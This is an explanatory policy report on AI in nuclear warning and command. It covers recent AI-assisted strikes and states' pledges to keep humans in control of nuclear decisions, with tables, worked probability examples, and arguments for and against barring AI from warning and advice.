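Su and colleagues describe two recent cases. In one, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues write, citing a Pakistani research centre, that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. But the danger came mainly from the missile's speed and target, and would have existed without AI.

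In the other case, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Losing a radar can make a government less certain whether an attack is coming, whatever the attacker intended. Su and colleagues also cite a Kyiv Post report that Ukraine trained the AI for its 2025 attack on Russian airfields at an aviation museum. A museum's old bombers can supply training examples, but nobody has such examples for a rival's newest launchers.

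Scharre and Depp reported that the United States used AI in its 2026 war against Iran. The New Republic credits AI-powered intelligence with making it possible to kill Iran's leaders so efficiently, and forecasts that the same tools will reach the nuclear arsenal. That forecast goes beyond the evidence from the war. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not show whether a government would trust AI when a single missed launcher could destroy a city.

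The forecast rests largely on "left of launch" plans to stop missiles before launch, for which there is some public evidence. The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, and reports that it now covers cyberattacks and sabotage as well as strikes on launchers. A review by the first Trump administration later made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defence. The US Air Force has also given Rhombus a $200 million contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions.

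None of this shows that the United States has an AI system for disabling another country's nuclear missiles. The New Republic infers that Rhombus's technology could be used for this, partly because the company reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. It also reports that 25,000 (78 percent) of about 32,000 predictions by a Rhombus product in 2023 were accurate. That percentage can't be used as *p* in the survival calculation, because predicting an event is different from finding and destroying a launcher.

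The plans could be dangerous even without such a system. A government that expects sabotage may doubt that its missiles will work later in a crisis, which gives it a reason to fire them early. RAND similarly warns that governments may have an incentive to strike first if they are unsure whether command systems and retaliatory forces would survive an attack.

### Responding to a threat that may not exist

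Governments plan against what they think a rival can do. Fetter and Sankaran argue that leaders who wrongly believe a cyberattack has compromised their nuclear command may take highly destabilising measures. The same applies to tracking. If a state with 20 launchers believes its rival has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it will act as if it faces an 82 percent chance of losing them all, even if the true chance of losing each launcher is 50 percent and ten would survive on average.

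A state's belief about whether a rival can find its launchers is hard to correct, because a rival that can't find them has no way to prove that, and one that can has a strong reason to keep its methods secret.

Fear that nuclear forces will become easier to track already influences proposals for new weapons. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues for mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. They also report that Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. FPRI warns that building more weapons to offset better tracking could drive arms races beyond what security requires.

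Some responses to a feared capability are safer than others if the capability turns out not to exist. Decoys and quieter submarines would have wasted money but not made war more likely. A policy of launching on warning would have exposed both countries to the risk of a launch triggered by a false alarm for as long as the policy was in force.

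## What does keeping a human in control leave unsolved?

Governments usually respond to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a human will stay in control. How well that promise addresses those worries depends on its wording, which varies considerably.

### Who has promised what

The United States made the most detailed promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. As Su and colleagues quote it, the country will keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. That year the United States, Britain and France also promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Shanahan points out that the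 joint paper does not mention AI.

China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

How many of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions depends on what counts as a promise. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Pakistan had endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI, which, according to Saltini, contains language similar to the American, British and French promise. India followed in October 2026, when its delegate at the United Nations supported the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

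That makes six, or seven if we include the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, who said in a 2024 interview that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the technology. His remark is more a judgement about current software than a promise about the future.

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents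 have nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

Three opponents of the nuclear resolution had promised something similar in 2022. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime", but that warning concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general. The nuclear resolution's wording may explain part of the opposition. The resolution covers whole systems, not just "critical" actions, and treats human control as a temporary measure until disarmament.

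Other forums have produced less. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that the 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document, apparently because of a dispute over references to Iran's nuclear programme. InDepthNews reports that language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed, was removed before the final draft, so agreement would not have produced a promise on AI anyway. In December 2026, 75 states called for full human control of nuclear weapons at a conference on the treaty banning them, according to the Indian news service ETV Bharat, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

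The United States and China took a further step in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That covers far more than nuclear weapons, but a human can be "involved" without being in control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

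Bessent had also announced a new US-China dialogue on AI earlier that month. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command.

The American promise of 2022 is executive policy, so a later president can change it without asking Congress. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the US military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

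### Which steps the promises cover

A nuclear decision runs from the first sensor reading through assessment and advice to the order and its execution. The texts cover different parts of that chain.

| Text | What must stay human | Does it cover warning and advice? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, where the action is "critical" | National policy |
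| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where the action is "critical" | Joint statement of policy |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Non-binding |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Control and oversight of NC3 systems | Yes, inside NC3 | Non-binding |
| Indian statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | National statement |
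| US-China understanding, 2026 | Involvement in "any military decisions" | Unclear | Spoken only |

The American, British and French promises are stronger than the US-China one because the word "informing" covers the work that precedes the order. But Su and colleagues point out that states have not specified which actions are critical. A missile alarm is surely critical. A satellite image that an analyst's software discarded three weeks earlier might also have been critical, though nobody would have known it at the time.

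The human's role is also undefined. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop it. Neither phrase fits a warning program very well, because the program takes no action that someone could approve or stop. It affects the outcome only through what people believe after reading its output.

Another gap comes from the looser American standard for conventional weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A program that recognises vehicles for conventional targeting could meet that standard and also supply an image to a nuclear planner. The stricter nuclear promise would apply only if somebody noticed that the program's output was being used in nuclear planning.

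A promise to keep a human in control of nuclear decisions can leave out how the information for those decisions is prepared. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and a separate executive council provides the information for its decision. India could keep its 2026 promise of human control in full even if software prepared everything the executive council passed on.

### When the choice comes before the order

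Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 former ministers take part in a crisis exercise, in two similar groups of 100 that face the same sensor data. The first group's software summarises the data as "attack likely", and 80 members order a launch. The second group's software is set to be more cautious and reports "cause unclear", and only 10 order a launch.

In both groups a human made every decision, so a promise like the US-China one would have been kept in all 200 cases. But whoever chose the software's setting had more influence over the launch than the person who ordered it. If we replaced one member of the first group with another at random, the order would change 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If we gave the first group the second group's summary, at least 70 of its 100 members would decide differently.

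A government could run an exercise like this on its own officials. This would define "human control" in a measurable way, as how much the order still depends on the person giving it.

The order of steps can also take the choice away from the leader. For example, a planning system recommends dispersing bombers on Monday, and a general approves this as a routine precaution. The rival sees this and disperses its own bombers on Tuesday. On Wednesday the leader receives an accurate warning of unusual activity at the rival's bases. The promises about nuclear use would not have applied on Monday, because nobody was deciding to use nuclear weapons, but Monday's decision helped create the danger the leader now faces.

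Software can also use up the leader's time. If staff spend six of ten minutes resolving a conflict between two programs, the leader has four minutes left. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

The promise about the order is still useful because it rules out a machine that launches by itself and leaves someone who can refuse. Scharre and Depp call the 2024 statement a valuable first step in their War on the Rocks interview. But the person who can refuse also needs a reason to do so, which the promise does not provide.

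### Who answers for advice that nobody can trace

In a hypothetical case, software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and a leader orders retaliation. The developer had trained it on simulated attacks and included too few satellite launches. A commander had accepted a sensitive setting because he feared missing a real attack. A staff officer had removed "wait for radar" from the list of options to save space. If any one of these people had acted differently, the war might not have started.

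People usually blame someone who could have known better and acted differently. The leader could have waited but had no way to know that the alarm was false. The developer could have known about the missing examples but not about the setting or the deleted option. Each has a partial excuse, and together these excuses may leave nobody to blame for the disaster. If nobody can reconstruct why the program raised the alarm, investigators can't tell how much the missing examples mattered.

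Holding the leader responsible regardless of AI's role settles who must answer to the public, but it does not give the leader the means to decide well. The argument for this is that responsibility comes with the office. Su and colleagues cite a similar opinion from the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee, which calls for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution" whatever functions AI performs.

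According to a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, states thought that human operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to use judgement, limit the system's tasks, change its mission and switch it off. A president with four minutes and a one-line summary can say no but has little of that information. Holding the president alone responsible would also leave the developer and the commander with less reason to be careful.

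Leaders have always relied on advice whose reasoning they could not trace. A president in 1983 could not check how an intelligence agency had reached its view of Soviet intentions, but he could ask the analyst what would change her mind. She would have to defend her answer to colleagues and might lose her reputation if she was wrong. A language model can answer the same question, but it faces no consequences if the answer is bad. This difference is one of degree, and it is smaller when a human adviser checks and signs the model's assessment.

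Traceable advice may also be less accurate. Saltini wrote in early 2025 that no technique could make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. If that still holds, a state has to decide how much accuracy to give up for advice that someone can explain afterwards.

Courts, inquiries and elections usually hold people accountable after the harm, but they might not exist after a general nuclear war. Most discussions of accountability don't face this problem. With nuclear weapons, people would have to be held responsible earlier. A named commander could sign for the false-alarm rate, a named official for the training data and a named officer for the list of options, each knowing that an inspector would review the choice in peacetime. Pakistan has proposed that states have a national body to oversee and investigate autonomous weapons and provide redress. A similar body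 could investigate nuclear false alarms, though its members would need access to some of a state's most closely guarded secrets.

### Safeguards on the machine

The simplest safeguard is to keep AI out of certain functions. A state could, for example, ban software from recommending nuclear options, which would avoid language models' inconsistent advice where it might do the most harm. The state would lose whatever speed and breadth the software offered. It would also have to prevent such advice from arriving indirectly, such as through an analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a crisis.

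Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI (software that produces text or images) used in assessments that support nuclear options. Labeling an assessment is easy, but it can draw on ten earlier reports, and its author may not know how each was written. The rule would also have to cover those reports, most of which have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

Keeping one warning channel free of AI addresses the danger that a single model will misread every sensor. People and simple fixed rules would interpret that channel's data, and nobody would raise the alert based on the AI channel alone. The state would have to pay for a second system and crew, and it would miss more attacks. If the AI channel catches 99 percent of attacks, the other catches 90 percent, and their errors are independent, only about 89 percent of attacks will be detected by both. A state that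 plans to launch on warning may be unwilling to miss that many.

Testing a program against an agreed failure rate would replace general claims of reliability with a number, but it would take many tests. A program that misses 1 percent of attacks has about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 tests without a miss. A program would therefore have to pass about 300 tests without a miss before we could be reasonably confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks. Showing with the same confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 checks would take about 300,000 checks without a false alarm.

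Testers can collect the 300,000 checks on ordinary days, but they have to simulate the 300 attacks, so the result applies only to attacks that resemble the simulations. They would also have to test again after a major software update, which conflicts with the main attraction of commercial AI, that it improves every few months.

A permanent record of the software's advice, including when it was given and what data it was based on, would help investigators divide responsibility. It would also show whether officials ever reject the advice. The record would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and advisers who expect an inquiry may write to protect themselves. These risks seem acceptable, since a state can't learn from its near misses without records.

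### Safeguards on the staff

Training staff to disagree with the software is meant to make them less likely to defer to it, but it may also lead them to reject good advice. The training therefore has to teach officers how the software fails and where to find evidence it has not processed. Officers' careers also need protection. An officer who delays an alert for a good reason and turns out to be wrong should not fare worse than one who passed on the software's mistake.

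Exercises with the system switched off would show whether staff can still do the work. If staff needed 20 minutes for an assessment that the software produces in one minute, a commander would know that they couldn't check the software's answer when a decision is due in ten. Such exercises take up staff time and require a separate practice system, because a warning centre can't switch off its live one. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

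### More time, and talks between rivals

More time to decide would make almost every other safeguard work better. Staff could consult the second channel, question the advice and telephone the rival. Giving up launch on warning would add the most time, but at the risk of losing silo missiles on the ground.

Governments have not been willing to accept that risk. Su and colleagues conclude that states seem to be holding more firmly to plans for launching on warning, but suggest that the risk of acting on AI-generated warnings could give rivals something to discuss. The idea of slowing things down long predates the debate about AI. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 criticising the practice of keeping nuclear weapons ready for immediate use.

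Rivals can hold talks to address each side's ignorance of how far the other relies on AI. They could start with definitions, since Chinese and American officials do not mean the same thing by NC3. Each side could then name the functions it keeps AI out of and describe how it tests AI in the others. Neither side could verify most of what the other said, so the talks would be better at correcting honest misunderstandings than at exposing lies.

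Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more optimistic than most writing on arms control. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months. It also argues that because much AI is commercial, its standards and testing methods are partly public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. The first argument is weaker for language models, because analysts may be able to use them long before their organisation formally adopts them.

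The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning could be useful sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

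Such a channel could keep a software fault from being mistaken for a deliberate move. A state preparing an attack could also use it to gain a few hours, by blaming its bomber movements on a software fault. The message would be more believable if the sender also did something that would set back an attack, such as returning the bombers to base while the other side watched.

### Bar AI from warning and advice, or judge each use

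The case for barring AI from warning and advice starts with how much is at stake. Saltini, who does not propose a complete ban, considers current deep-learning models unfit for nuclear use because they are unreliable, opaque, open to cyberattack and hard to align with human values. Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which holds that those who want to introduce a dangerous technology should first show that it is safe.

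A ban would also guard against gradual change. A committee that judges programs one at a time might approve twenty, each reasonable on its own, and end up with a warning system that nobody understands as a whole. Shanahan fears that small errors could spread between connected systems this way. A rival would also find a ban easier to understand than a long list of approved uses.

Those who prefer to judge each use reply that "AI" is too broad a category to ban. A ban might exclude a program that spots a broken sensor along with a chatbot that recommends a strike. Saltini would judge a use by the type of model, its place in the system, and the amount of human control and backup. She expects AI to help most in narrow functions with oversight and redundancy. Doing without AI is also risky, because some past false alarms had causes that better software could have recognised. Since AI will affect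 intelligence from outside NC3 anyway, a ban might make leaders wrongly confident that no AI had shaped their briefing.

Much of the dispute is about whether anyone could show that a particular use is safe enough. Suppose the existing equipment produces one dangerous false alarm every ten years, and new software would prevent nine out of ten of them. The software would still increase the total if it caused new kinds of dangerous false alarm more than nine times a century. To be reasonably confident that it doesn't, a state would have to run it for about 33 years without any of these new false alarms. It could shorten the wait by running the software on recorded data, but those records contain few crises and no nuclear attacks.

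That calculation is a reason for caution, but more so for some uses than others. A program that distinguishes a missile's plume from sunlight can learn from plenty of real examples, and its designers can run it beside the old system for years before anyone relies on it. No such record exists for a program that estimates whether an adversary intends to attack, or for a language model that recommends a nuclear response. A state would have good reason to ban these uses by default and require anyone who wants an exception to prove the case for it.

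Even the resolution that most nuclear-armed states opposed accepts that NC3 systems may contain AI, and demands human control of those systems rather than a complete ban. Su and colleagues report that some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the phrase "human control" because they fear it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their objection helped remove the phrase from an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023.
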